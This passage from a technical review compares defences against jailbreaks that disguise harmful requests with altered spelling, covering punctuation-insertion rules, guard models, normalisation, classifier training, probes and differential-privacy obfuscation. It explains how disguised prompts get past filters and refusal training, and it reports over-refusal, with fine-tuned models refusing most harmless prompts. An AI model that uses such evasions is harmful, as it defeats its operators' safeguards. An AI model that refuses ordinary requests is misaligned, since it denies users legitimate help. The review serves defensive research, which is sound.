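The model would receive "Where ;can I buy a paper (lantern) for the garden party:?" The rule adds four marks, and the budget allows seven tokens.

The example that Reš and colleagues print is denser, with eight marks added to a five-word question when the stated budget would allow only three tokens. Either the example just illustrates the operations, or the software measures length in some other way. Every word in the example stays whole, but with a real tokenizer a mark could land inside a long word.

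### The search for a rule

The search looks for the rule R that maximises

−Σ J(M(R(pᵢ)), gᵢ) − λ × Σ (|R(pᵢ)| − |pᵢ|) / |pᵢ|.

Here pᵢ is a jailbreak prompt, gᵢ is the harmful request behind it, and R(pᵢ) is the rewritten prompt. M is the model's answer, and J is a score from 0 to 10 for how fully that answer meets the request. The second sum is the length penalty, but its weight, λ = 0.01, is too small to affect the search much.

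Since there is no smooth path from one arrangement of punctuation marks to another, Reš and colleagues use genetic programming, which breeds better rules from existing ones:

1. Create 50 random rules.
2. Apply each rule to the 230 training prompts, have a model answer them, and have a judge model score the answers.
3. Choose parents by repeatedly drawing three rules and taking the best of them.
4. Swap branches between some parents and randomly change some anchors, operations or marks. Repair any rule that now breaks the limits on length and spacing.
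5. Carry the two best rules over unchanged, and return to step 2.

After 105 generations, the program returns the best rule it has found. Each generation needs 11,500 answers, so the whole search takes about 1.2 million answers and as many judgements. The operator runs the search once. Afterwards, the only extra computation per prompt comes from the added punctuation.

In *A Novel Defense Method against Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models*, the master's thesis behind AlcaTRAz, Kaška (2026) reports that a rule trained on one model also worked on models with very different tokenizers. This would let an operator switch models without searching for a new rule.

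The objective does not reward good answers to harmless questions. A rule that confused the model completely would get an excellent score, since an answer unrelated to the harmful request counts as 0. Only the limits on length and spacing, and the fact that words stay whole, protect ordinary users. Reš and colleagues left out a term for usefulness to reduce the computation needed for the search, and checked the effect on harmless questions afterwards.

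### Results on 33 models

They tested the rule on 33 open models with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi. The harmful prompts came from 1,120 requests, each in its plain form and in 22 jailbreak versions. The harmless prompts were 1,120 questions from Quora, a question-and-answer website. They scored the responses to both kinds of prompt on the same scale from 0 to 10, where 10 meant a full answer.

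| Measure | No defence | AlcaTRAz |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, harmful requests | 6.65 | 4.48 |
| Harmful requests scoring 8–10 | 49.8% | 26.9% |
| Harmful requests scoring 3–7 | 44.1% | 23.0% |
| Harmful requests scoring 0–2 | 6.1% | 50.1% |
| Mean score, harmless questions | 8.62 | 8.35 |

The rule cut the mean score for harmful requests by about a third and reduced performance on harmless ones by about 3%. *Evolving Robust Defenses*, an earlier student paper by Kaška on the same defence, reports that 87.8% of harmless prompts still got a proper response, within 1.1 percentage points of the rate without the defence.

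The bottom band grew by 44 points, nearly half of which came from answers that would otherwise have scored between 3 and 7. Reš and colleagues describe this band as refusals, but irrelevant answers also score low on their scale. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models that lost track of a long, complicated jailbreak. The harmless questions are too short and simple to rule this out.

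More than a quarter of the answers to harmful requests still scored 8 or higher. The median score fell for 21 of the 23 prompt forms, typically by three points, but the median was still 8 for an attack that optimises its string by random search.

These figures are for single attempts. If each attempt independently had a 26.9% chance of a top-band answer, an attacker who tried five times would get at least one 79% of the time, compared with 97% without the defence. Real attempts aren't independent, since some requests and models are much easier to attack than others, but retries would still make the defence look weaker than it does in the single-attempt figures.

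### Weighing safety against usefulness

Reš and colleagues compared AlcaTRAz with the token-deleting defence RA-LLM, the guard model Llama Guard and Goal Prioritization, a standing instruction that tells the model to put safety before helpfulness. Their composite score adds the drop in the harmful score to the change in the harmless score:

S = (harmful score without defence − harmful score with it) + (harmless score with defence − harmless score without it).

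With no defence, S is zero. The published averages give these results:

| Defence | Harmful score | Safety gain | Harmless score | Change in usefulness | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlcaTRAz | 4.48 | 2.17 | 8.35 | −0.27 | 1.90 |
| RA-LLM | 5.52 | 1.13 | 8.28 | −0.34 | 0.79 |
| Llama Guard | 1.30 | 5.35 | 1.10 | −7.52 | −2.17 |
| Goal Prioritization | 5.98 | 0.67 | 5.70 | −2.92 | −2.25 |

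AlcaTRAz also had the highest composite score in 73.4% of the 726 combinations of model and attack, and RA-LLM had the highest in 23.5%. AlcaTRAz beats RA-LLM and Goal Prioritization on both safety and usefulness, so no choice of weights would rank either above it, although its lead over RA-LLM on harmless questions is only 0.07 points.

With RA-LLM, 52.7% of answers to harmful requests scored 8 to 10, compared with 49.8% without a defence. RA-LLM as published shouldn't raise this share, because it can only add refusals and otherwise passes on the model's original answer. The implementation or the set of prompts may have differed, which makes RA-LLM's composite less certain too.

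The order of AlcaTRAz and Llama Guard depends on the weights. If a point of safety counts w times as much as a point of usefulness, Llama Guard overtakes AlcaTRAz when

5.35w − 7.52 > 2.17w − 0.27,

or when w is above about 2.3. An operator whose model could help someone do serious damage might well choose a higher weight than that.

However, using equal weights also means treating harmful and harmless prompts as equally common. If one prompt in a hundred is harmful, preventing a point of harmful compliance must be worth at least 12 times as much as a point of usefulness for AlcaTRAz to improve on having no defence. The ratio would have to be about 226 for Llama Guard to overtake AlcaTRAz.

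### Llama Guard's score on harmless questions

These comparisons rely on Llama Guard's harmless score of 1.10, which is hard to believe. If a blocked question scores 0 and the other answers keep their usual average of 8.62, the guard must have blocked about 87% of ordinary Quora questions. By the same reasoning, it blocked about 80% of the harmful prompts. Blocking harmless questions at least as often as jailbreaks suggests a fault in the set-up rather than a strict guard.

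Other studies found much smaller side effects. In a controlled comparison of 15 defences, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) found that checking answers with Llama Guard lowered the quality of responses to ordinary instructions by an average of 4.1% across three models. Li, Wu and Liu also found a small effect for Llama-Guard-3, which increased refusals by less than one percentage point.

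*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) reports results closer to those of Reš and colleagues. A Llama model scored 13.6% on a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, and 2.6% or less when Llama Guard checked either the prompts or the answers. The guard therefore didn't cause most of the failures. Quora questions should also be much easier for a guard than prompts chosen to look harmful.

Reš and colleagues say that their result may depend on the guard's threshold and their implementation, and that the rejected questions need an error analysis. The outcome could change the ranking, because with equal weights Llama Guard would overtake AlcaTRAz if it blocked fewer than 40% of the questions, which would raise its harmless score above 5.17.

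Correcting the fault would probably also make the guard stop fewer attacks, because a set-up that blocks nearly everything blocks nearly every attack. If Llama Guard reduced usefulness by only 4.1%, it would have to lower the harmful score by about 34% to match AlcaTRAz. Luo and Han measured a 67% drop in attack success when the guard checked answers. In *HE-Guardrail*, where it checked only prompts, average attack success fell from 11.0% to 7.1%, a drop of about 35%. These studies used different attacks and counted full successes rather than points on a scale, so they don't establish which defence is better, but they make it doubtful that AlcaTRAz is better than a properly working guard.

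### Whether the search is necessary

Reš and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't shown that learning is needed. They didn't compare their rule with the same amount of punctuation inserted at random, or with a simple handwritten pattern. If random punctuation worked as well, the 1.2 million answers would have been unnecessary.

The AlcaTRAz evaluation left out SmoothLLM on the grounds that its character edits would make it nearly a variant of AlcaTRAz. But the comparison needed a close variant that doesn't use a search. SmoothLLM alone wouldn't have been enough, because it also damages words and takes a vote over the responses to several copies of the prompt. A fairer test would use one copy of each prompt and place the same number of punctuation marks beside words at random.

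Tests of two other learned defences, RPO and DPP, give some reason for caution. Each uses a search to find a piece of defensive text, which the operator adds to every prompt. Luo and Han found that they cut attack success by only about 2% on average and lowered the quality of ordinary responses by 16.3% and 7.1% respectively. Adding text differs from inserting punctuation, and Luo and Han counted an attack as successful if any of several attempts worked, a stricter test than allowing one attempt per prompt. But nobody outside the Brno group appears to have tested AlcaTRAz under comparable conditions.

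The test also doesn't show how the rule handles an unfamiliar attack method. The 230 training prompts came from ten cybersecurity requests, each in the same 22 jailbreak versions that Reš and colleagues later applied to new requests for testing. Of the 1,120 test requests, 500 came from the same cybersecurity collection as the training requests. According to Kaška, a request's source collection predicts an attack's success better than the attack method does, so separate results for the two sources would be more useful to an operator than the pooled average.

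### One judge for training and testing

Gemma3:12b, a Google model, scored the answers during the search and the final test. Reš and colleagues chose it from 15 candidates by comparing their scores with those of five people on 1,104 examples. Its scores differed from the human consensus by 1.42 points on average, which is about as close as one could expect given how much the people disagreed among themselves. Random errors also largely cancel out over hundreds of thousands of answers.

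Systematic errors in the judge's scores don't cancel out. The search keeps any rule that lowers the scores given by Gemma, the judge, even if the answers are just as harmful. For example, punctuation in the prompt might lead a model to answer in an unusual style that Gemma scores too low. Testing on new prompts doesn't remove the problem, because Gemma makes the same systematic errors on them.

Such errors can be large. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four other safety judges were, on average, only slightly better than chance at matching human labels on answers to jailbreaks. The sample was hard because it included only answers that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate agreement between judges on individual answers.

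Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a jailbreak that succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but on 64% and 36% according to ChatGPT. Rescoring the existing answers with a second judge, unrelated to Gemma, would be an easy check on AlcaTRAz.

### Longer tasks and lost refusals

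The small loss on harmless prompts applies to short factual questions. Reš and colleagues didn't test code, long documents, conversations, multi-step problems, or languages other than English. Code and arithmetic are the obvious risks, since inserting a hyphen before the last number turns "12 / 4" into "12 / -4".

*ArithmAttack* (Abedin, Qamar and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar effect by inserting random punctuation between the words of school mathematics problems. With one mark for every two words, accuracy fell in all eight models tested, which had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 82.3% to 77.0%, and Gemma-2-2B from 49.7% to 35.6%. On a second, easier set of problems, the Llama model fell from 99.4% to 83.9%. AlcaTRAz inserts punctuation by a learned rule rather than at random, but it permits this amount. An operator whose users ask for calculations should therefore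 expect a loss larger than 3%.

The test also covers only the weakest of the three kinds of attacker that Reš and colleagues distinguish, one who doesn't know that the defence exists. They don't claim that the defence protects against an attacker who knows the rule and prepares prompts for it.

The AlcaTRAz paper reports, without giving a number, rare cases in which a model refused a harmful prompt but answered the rewritten version. Retokenization and SmoothLLM showed signs of the same side effect. RA-LLM avoids it by keeping any refusal of the original prompt. AlcaTRAz can't do this because it never shows the model the original.

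## Repairing the text, the filter or the model

All the defences so far disturb the prompt and rely on attacks failing before ordinary questions do. An operator can also restore altered text to its standard form, or train the filter or the model to understand it despite the alterations. If this works, the safeguard recognises the same words as the model, which closes the comprehension gap.

### Cleaning a word step by step

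Computers store text in Unicode, a standard that gives each character its own number. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same but have different numbers, so a word list or a tokenizer treats them as unrelated.

Normalisation undoes such differences one kind at a time. Suppose someone writes "lantern" with a capital L, a Cyrillic "а", a full-width "ｎ" (a wide form used alongside Chinese and Japanese characters), an invisible character, a 3 in place of the "e" and a space before the last letter. A cleaning program could restore the word like this, with a dot marking the invisible character:

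| Step | Change | The word afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | Lаｎt·3r n |
| Look-alike letters | Cyrillic "а" to Latin "a" | Laｎt·3r n |
| Unicode form | Full-width "ｎ" to ordinary "n" | Lant·3r n |
| Invisible characters | Delete | Lant3r n |
| Case | Capital to small letter | lant3r n |
| Digits used as letters | 3 to "e" | lanter n |
| Spacing | Join the pieces | lantern |
| Spelling | Nothing left to correct | lantern |

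The Unicode step replaces variant forms with their standard Unicode characters. It doesn't change the Cyrillic letter, because Unicode treats it as a distinct letter, not a variant of the Latin one. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector for machine-written text, gives this as the reason for using a separate table of look-alikes.

The same study found that cleaning only the texts the detector had to classify was an effective defence. Cleaning its training texts removed the altered examples it could have learned from, so the final version trains on raw text.

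### Why spaces are harder to undo than letters

Li and colleagues tested normalisation on the five open models in which altered spelling had weakened refusals. They took altered prompts that had switched the first-token signal from refusal to compliance, normalised them, and counted how often the refusal signal returned. For digits in place of letters and for irregular capitals, it returned on 60% to 100% of the prompts, depending on the model. For spaces inside words, it never returned in four of the five models. Two of the five results for spaces, including one of the zeros, come from three prompts or fewer, so only three of the zeros provide much evidence.

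A substitution such as 3 for "e" has a fixed inverse, so the program can reverse it without knowing which word it is in. But a space inserted into a word is the same character as a space between words, so the program has to infer which ones belong. "Where can I buy a paper lan tern?" has seven spaces, and if each could be real or inserted, the sentence has 2^7 = 128 readings. The program can rule out most of them with a dictionary, but a dictionary doesn't help it choose between "green house" and "greenhouse", which are both correct English.

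The right decision also depends on how often people split words. Take the sentence "We grow tomatoes in a green house", and suppose that a language model gives "greenhouse" a probability of 0.02 at that point and "green house" a probability of 0.0001. If s is the chance that a writer who means "greenhouse" puts a space in it, the program should join the two words when

0.02 × s > 0.0001,

or when s is above 1 in 200. Among ordinary users s may well be lower than that, and among people trying to get past a filter it is much higher. No single rule suits both groups.

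Despite the zeros, inserted spaces can sometimes be repaired. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) put a cleaning program that includes a spacing step in front of a Polish safety classifier. On 520 prompts, inserted spaces lowered the classifier's F1, averaged over five categories of harmful content, from 0.496 to 0.409, and cleaning brought it back to 0.485. Over all six kinds of alteration they tried, cleaning recovered about three quarters of the loss. They caution that the program was reversing changes they had made themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who chooses different ones.

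Restoring only some of the altered words may also be enough to bring back the refusal signal. This could explain why cleaning restored the signal in 44% to 100% of cases when Li and colleagues combined several kinds of alteration in the same prompt.

### What cleaning damages

Each cleaning step also changes text that nobody has disguised. Lowercasing text turns "Polish" into "polish". Replacing digits with letters turns "MP3" into "mpe", so Górski and colleagues exempt numbers, web addresses and email addresses. Removing accents, which the *DeBERTa-ConPara* pipeline does, would turn the Polish word "sąd" (court) into "sad" (orchard). A spelling corrector that prefers common words could change the surname "Lanter" to "lantern". Collapsing spaces can break Python code, because the spaces at the start of a line determine what the program does.

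*Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the damage that cleaning text can do in robots that follow written instructions. Stripping punctuation could change a valid instruction into a different one. Cleaning up spaces and Unicode forms did not remove ordinary typing errors. The strongest method replaced each instruction with the nearest one on a fixed list, but it sometimes picked the wrong one, and the robot could no longer follow instructions that weren't on the list.

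An operator can avoid garbled answers by cleaning only a copy of the prompt. The filter checks both versions, and the model receives the original. A mistake in cleaning can then cause a false alarm but can't change the question. *ClawGuard* (2026), a security layer for AI agents that use software tools, cleans commands in this way so that its rules can recognise them. If a command looks heavily disguised, it asks the user for approval instead of relying on the repair. However, the model's refusal training still has to work on the altered text.

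### What spam filters learned

Broken-up words were a problem for email filters long before they were one for chatbots. According to *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016), early filters looked for words typical of spam, and spammers responded by splitting those words with spaces and symbols. *A Suffix Tree Approach to Email Filtering* points out that a filter that counts words treats a word with a full stop inside it as a completely new word.

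That paper considers two remedies. The filter can compare strings of characters rather than whole words, so that "lan.tern" still shares "tern" with earlier messages about lanterns. Alternatively, a program can change broken words back into real ones before the filter runs. This second remedy also helps character-based filters, because matching a whole word is better evidence than matching part of one.

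Spammers still use the trick. *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024) found 186 emails in which the sender had added characters inside words that the recipient couldn't see. *VBSF* (2025) renders each email as an image and reads the text off the image, which leaves out any characters hidden from the recipient but keeps visible separators.

The most useful comparison of remedies comes from text messages. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAST*, worked with real Chinese messages sent over a mobile network, where senders of fraud and other unwanted content disguise the revealing words. They trained the same nine-billion-parameter model in four ways and tested it on 1,000 messages, about a quarter of them harmless:

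| Method | Correct label | Risky messages caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on labels only | 75.8% | 79.2% | 0.67 s |
| Add 20,000 more disguised examples | 80.6% | 85.1% | 0.68 s |
| Restore the text, then classify it | 83.4% | 86.2% | 1.42 s |
| ReCAST | 86.6% | 89.5% | 0.71 s |

ReCAST trains a filter to restore altered text, but the finished filter labels messages without writing out the restored version. In the first stage of training, the model learns to mark the altered parts of a message, name the kind of alteration, write out the restored text and label the message. In the second stage, it learns to give only the label, but a tenth of the examples keep the longer format so that it doesn't lose the ability to restore text. The finished filter therefore needs one pass, whereas restoring the text before classifying it takes two, and any mistakes in the restored text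 reach the classifier.

Marking the altered parts seems to be essential. A version that used only the first stage labelled 82.9% of messages correctly. Without the marks and the names of the alterations, its accuracy dropped to 73.8%, lower than with training on labels alone. Huang and colleagues ran each version only once, but the difference is large.

ReCAST also flagged 2.8% of harmless messages, no more than the slower restoring method. But if one in a hundred messages on a real network were risky, about three in four flagged messages would be false alarms. This is one reason Huang and colleagues recommend combining ReCAST with other checks.

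### Training the model to refuse altered requests

If refusals fail because safety training contains no altered prompts, adding some should help. Li and colleagues tested this in a grid of 68 configurations on the same five models, comparing supervised training with preference training. In supervised training, the model learns to imitate a refusal for each harmful request. In preference training, it gets a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request, and learns to make the refusal more probable relative to the harmful answer.

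The configurations also varied the number of training examples, the share of ordinary helpful examples among them, and whether half of the harmful prompts had altered spelling. To measure attack success, Li and colleagues tried up to 200 altered versions of each of 200 harmful requests and counted partly harmful answers as successes. They measured over-refusal on 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The table shows the results for the largest standard training size, up to 1,000 examples, with altered prompts included.

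| Model | Attack success: before | Preference | Supervised | Harmless prompts refused: before | Preference | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 35.5% | 6.0% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 66.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.0% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 30.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 32.4% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 8.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 13.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14.0% | 18.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 5.6% | 66.8% |

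Preference training didn't reliably stop attacks, though it hardly changed how often the models refused harmless prompts. Its best result was on Mistral, where attack success fell from 35% to 28%. When Li and colleagues repeated the Mistral training four times with fewer examples and different random starting points, attack success ranged from 20% to 37%. More training data didn't fix Llama or Qwen-2.5.

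Li and colleagues report that supervised training reduced attacks on Llama, Mistral and Gemma, three of the five models. Mistral improved by only 4.5 points, though, and they warn against reading much into differences below 10 points because their judge models disagreed by up to 18 points about the same configuration. Llama and Gemma improved clearly, but they refused two thirds of the harmless prompts.

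The altered prompts probably didn't cause most of this over-refusal. When Li and colleagues gave Llama the same amount of supervised training with normal spelling only, it refused 67.6% of the harmless prompts, slightly more than with altered prompts. When they trained it on 200 examples instead of 1,000, including altered ones, it refused only 8.4% of the harmless prompts, but attacks still succeeded on 29.5% of requests. Llama seems to have learned to refuse more of everything as training went on.

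### A paired test for real repair

A model can have a low attack success rate because it recognises altered harmful requests or because it refuses almost anything. Li and colleagues therefore propose a paired test to distinguish the two. They start with harmful and harmless prompts that the model leans towards refusing. A search program then alters the spelling to try to switch the first-token signal to compliance. The score is the share of prompts on which the program succeeds.

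A well-repaired model should become hard to turn on harmful prompts, while the harmless ones stay about as easy to turn as before. If both become hard to turn, the model has simply become more inclined to refuse. The three models with reduced attack success showed the second pattern:

| Model, after supervised training | Change on harmful prompts | Change on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −55 points | −68 points |
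| Mistral-7B | −72 points | −91 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | −94 points | −87 points |
| Qwen-3-4B | −24 points | +3 points |

Qwen-3-4B comes closest to a real repair, but the success rate of attacks on it fell by only one point, while its over-refusal rate rose by more than five. Preference training never led to general refusal, but it left harmful prompts almost as easy to turn into successful attacks as before.

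The test is new, and its harmless half depends on few prompts, because models wrongly lean towards refusing only some of the 50 that Li and colleagues used. The test still supports their conclusion that missing training examples are part of the problem and that adding them isn't enough, at least with this method, which trains only a small set of extra weights.

The training data may explain part of the failure. Li and colleagues describe altering harmful prompts but not harmless ones, so a model could do well in training by treating odd spelling itself as a reason to refuse. Adding altered harmless prompts with helpful answers would remove that shortcut.

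Varied tokenizations offer another way to build such a training set. For a prompt x with the desired answer y, the training would minimise the average of

−log p(y | t)

over many tokenizations t from T(x), where y is a refusal if x is harmful and a helpful answer if it is not. The model would learn that its decision shouldn't depend on where the tokenizer cuts the words. So far the evidence for this kind of training concerns accuracy and not refusals. The method also wouldn't cover added characters, because T(x) contains only tokenizations of the unchanged text.

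### Two ways of counting SmoothLLM's failures

Li and colleagues also tested SmoothLLM, using ten copies of each prompt with a tenth of the characters swapped, and scored it in two ways. The first score covers only the requests that the model refused in normal spelling, a convention they attribute to the original SmoothLLM paper. The second covers all 200 requests and treats any that the model didn't refuse in normal spelling as failures.

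| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM, first count | SmoothLLM, all 200 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 5.6% | 15.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.0% | 20.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.0% | 5.4% | 20.5% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 8.5% | 4.5% | 14.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 40.5% |

Mistral refused 104 of the 200 requests in normal spelling, and 21 of those (20.2%) got past SmoothLLM. Adding the 96 it did not refuse brings the total to 117 of 200, or 58.5%.

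Neither figure can be fairly compared with the undefended model's. The first leaves out the requests on which Mistral was weakest. The second counts 96 answers as harmful without checking them, although the undefended model gave harmful answers to only 70 requests, even with up to 200 attempts at each. The test software also never applied SmoothLLM to those 96 requests, whereas the published method edits every prompt. The true rate could be from 10.5%, if all 96 answers were harmless, to 58.5%.

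Which defence looks better depends on the count used. By the first count, SmoothLLM has a lower rate than the best preference-trained version for all five models, though Li and colleagues say it does better on only three. By the second count, it does worse on four.

### Reasoning before answering

A model can also repair the text before answering or refusing. When Qwen-3-4B used its optional mode of writing out its reasoning first, attack success fell from 5.5% to 1.5% (from 11 of 200 requests to 3). Li and colleagues examined 154 of the reasoning texts and found that in 99% of the refusals, the reasoning explicitly addressed safety. In the examples they print, the model first rewrote the broken-up words in normal spelling.

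This would explain the improvement, since refusal training covers requests in normal spelling. The model normalises the text itself, using the whole sentence to decide which spaces belong.

Asking for an analysis doesn't work for every model. Li and colleagues told two models without a reasoning mode to analyse the request before answering, and tested each on 50 altered requests. Mistral's refusal rate rose from 36% to 62%, but Llama's fell from 70% to 64%. Reasoning also makes every answer longer, including those to harmless questions, which raises the operator's costs.

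### Models that read bytes

Another option is to use a model without a tokenizer, since the tokenizer turns a small change in the text into a large change in the model's input. A byte-level model reads the bytes of the text directly, so its input for "lan-tern" is the seven bytes of "lantern" plus one for the hyphen. The toy tokenizer described earlier turns "lantern" into one token and "lan-tern" into three, none of which is the token for "lantern".

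Li and colleagues mention tokenizer-free models as a likely remedy but didn't test any. A byte-level model would still have to learn that the extra hyphen means nothing, and its refusal training would still need to cover altered requests. Its input would also be longer. Zhuo and colleagues found that cutting text into characters didn't protect Qwen3-30B from extra characters. However, that model had learned to read ordinary tokens, and one trained on bytes from the start might do better.

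### Checking the prompt and the answer together

An output filter can catch what an input filter misses, but only if the answer reveals the topic. If a customer asks about "lan-terns", the shop's chatbot might say only that they cost ten euros and fold flat. No word in the prompt matches the input filter's list, and the answer alone could describe many products. A checker has to read both to identify the topic.

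Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe such a checker at Anthropic, the company behind Claude. Its earlier system used one classifier to read the prompt and another to read the answer without the prompt. Testers got past it by spreading a request across harmless-looking text, or by getting answers in coded language that made sense only alongside the prompt. Two of these disguises also lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%.

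The new classifier checks the prompt first, then rereads the whole exchange as the model writes its answer. In tests with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, people found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier system. That is less than half the rate, but the numbers are small. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would reveal about 4.2 weaknesses on average, with a 21% chance of two or fewer. Finding a jailbreak that worked on all eight test questions also took longer. It took about 27 hours on average with the earlier system, and the only one found against the new classifier took 100 hours.

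Using a language model classifier to read every exchange increased the system's use of computing power by about 50%. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this by adding a lighter first check that sends only suspicious exchanges to the classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the first check sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. The system used 3.5% of the computing power of the earlier safeguards. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

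### Reading the model's internal state

The cheap first check is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states instead of its text. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the idea as a tool for studying neural networks. For a hidden state h, a linear probe calculates

p(harmful) = σ(w · h + b),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ squeezes the result into a value between 0 and 1. The model has to compute h anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

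A probe scores every token, and the operator has to combine the scores. The linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) averages them over the whole text. Cunningham and colleagues wanted to stop an answer while the model was still writing it, so they trained with averages over 16 tokens, which keeps a single odd token from triggering an alarm. Their probe missed 1.4% of about 7,000 recorded jailbreaks, almost as few as a classifier that needs much more compute. Their errors differed, and combining the two worked better than using either alone. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

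A probe could narrow the comprehension gap because it uses the model's own processing of the altered prompt. Yang and colleagues found that models put broken-up words back together in their early layers. If the model recognises "lantern", a probe on a later layer would therefore get a hidden state that already contains the word, however the customer spelled it.

Whether the probe uses that information depends on what it has learned. Li and colleagues found that altered spelling also weakens the refusal signal inside the model, so a probe that relies on this signal would fail when the refusals do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, notes that a successful probe shows only a correlation between hidden states and a property of the text. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that the internal signals for whether a statement is true rely on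 superficial resemblance, and signals for harmfulness may have the same weakness. The jailbreak results from Cunningham and colleagues don't settle this, because they pool all kinds of attack. A direct test would be to train a probe on normal spelling and measure how many altered requests it still flags, counting only requests the model has demonstrably understood.

A probe needs the model's hidden states, which an operator who rents access to another company's model doesn't get. An operator with full access can also change those states. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) convert a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in which each entry is more likely to stand for a single concept. They find the entries that shift when a jailbreak is added to a harmful request, and push those back while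 the model answers.

On four models and thirteen attacks, this method gave more protection for the same loss of usefulness than changing the hidden states directly. Stronger protection still made the models worse at following ordinary instructions. The method learns from pairs of a request and a jailbreak that contains it word for word, because it compares the same tokens in both. A request with broken-up words has different tokens, so it can't be used in such a pair unless the pieces are matched to the original words.

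## Users who obscure their own prompts

Repairing altered text helps operators, but it also undoes changes that users make on purpose. For example, an employee might ask a chatbot to shorten an email about a client called Mr Lanter and type the name as "Lan-ter". If the employer checks outgoing text against a list of client names, the hyphen may hide the name from that check, but it won't hide it from the provider that runs the model, because the model can read broken-up words.

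Obscuring a prompt gives a user only limited privacy from the provider, because the provider can recover any detail that the model can. A user can therefore hide a detail from the provider only when the model doesn't need it for the task. For example, a model can shorten an email without knowing the client's name, but it can't check the spelling of a name it never received.

People other than the provider may also see a user's prompts. *Privacy Preserving Prompt Engineering* (Edemacu and Wu, 2024) considers intruders who get around the provider's interface, and mentions a software bug that exposed ChatGPT users' chat histories. If users rewrite their prompts before sending them, these observers get only the altered text, though they can also use a model to read it.

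### Replacing characters at random

Batan Arachchige and colleagues treat the provider's model as the adversary. Their method uses differential privacy, which adds random noise so that an output reveals only a limited amount about the input. A parameter ε sets the limit, and a smaller ε means more noise. The method keeps each character with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

and otherwise replaces it with one of the other k − 1 characters, chosen at random. Here k is 94, the number of printable keyboard characters without the space.

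At ε = 7, e^ε is about 1,097, so a character stays unchanged with probability 1,097/1,190, or 0.92. All seven letters of "lantern" stay unchanged with probability 0.92^7, or about 0.57. At ε = 5.5, these probabilities fall to 0.72 and 0.10.

The formal guarantee is that no character is more than e^ε times as likely as another to produce a given output. The exponents add up across a word, so at ε = 5.5, one seven-letter word may be up to e^38.5 (about 50 million billion) times as likely as another to produce the same noisy text. A guarantee this loose means little by itself, and the protection depends on how well someone can guess the original.

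### Why common words come back

An ideal guesser would weigh each candidate word w of the right length by

P(w | context) × e^(ε × a),

where a is the number of positions in which w agrees with the noisy text. Suppose that noise turns "lantern" into "la7te%n". Hardly any other English word agrees in the same five places, and if the word before it is "paper", the context favours "lantern" too.

Batan Arachchige and colleagues give the example of a patient called Chervy, whose name becomes "Ch%r$y". The four remaining letters fit "Cherry" and "Charly" as well as they fit "Chervy", so a guesser has to rely on context. The context shows only that the word is a name, and "Chervy" is the rarest of the three.

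The protection weakens if the observer has a list of possible names. If "Chervy" is on a clinic's patient list and every other name of that length matches the noisy text in at most one place, then at ε = 5.5 "Chervy" is at least e^(3 × 5.5), or about 15 million, times more likely than any of the others to have produced that text. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge this problem but treat it as a different kind of attack because it needs outside information. A provider may well have such information from a user's account or earlier prompts.

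Repetition also weakens the protection, because each copy of a name gets fresh noise. If a seven-letter name appears five times at ε = 5.5, an observer who compares the copies and picks the most common character in each position will recover it more than 80% of the time. With one copy, the name stays unchanged only 10% of the time. A program that applied the same noise to every copy would avoid this.

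### Privacy and usefulness in practice

Batan Arachchige and colleagues tested the method on 1,304 medical records and 10,000 emails, using GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-8B to restore the text. The table shows GPT-4o mini's results on the medical records, where private words include names, addresses and record numbers.

| ε | Chance that a character survives | Ordinary words restored | Private words restored |
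|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 37% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| 5.0 | 61% | 42.9% | 6.0% |
| 5.5 | 72% | 70.0% | 17.9% |
| 6.0 | 81% | 83.1% | 33.9% |
| 7.0 | 92% | 92.5% | 74.1% |

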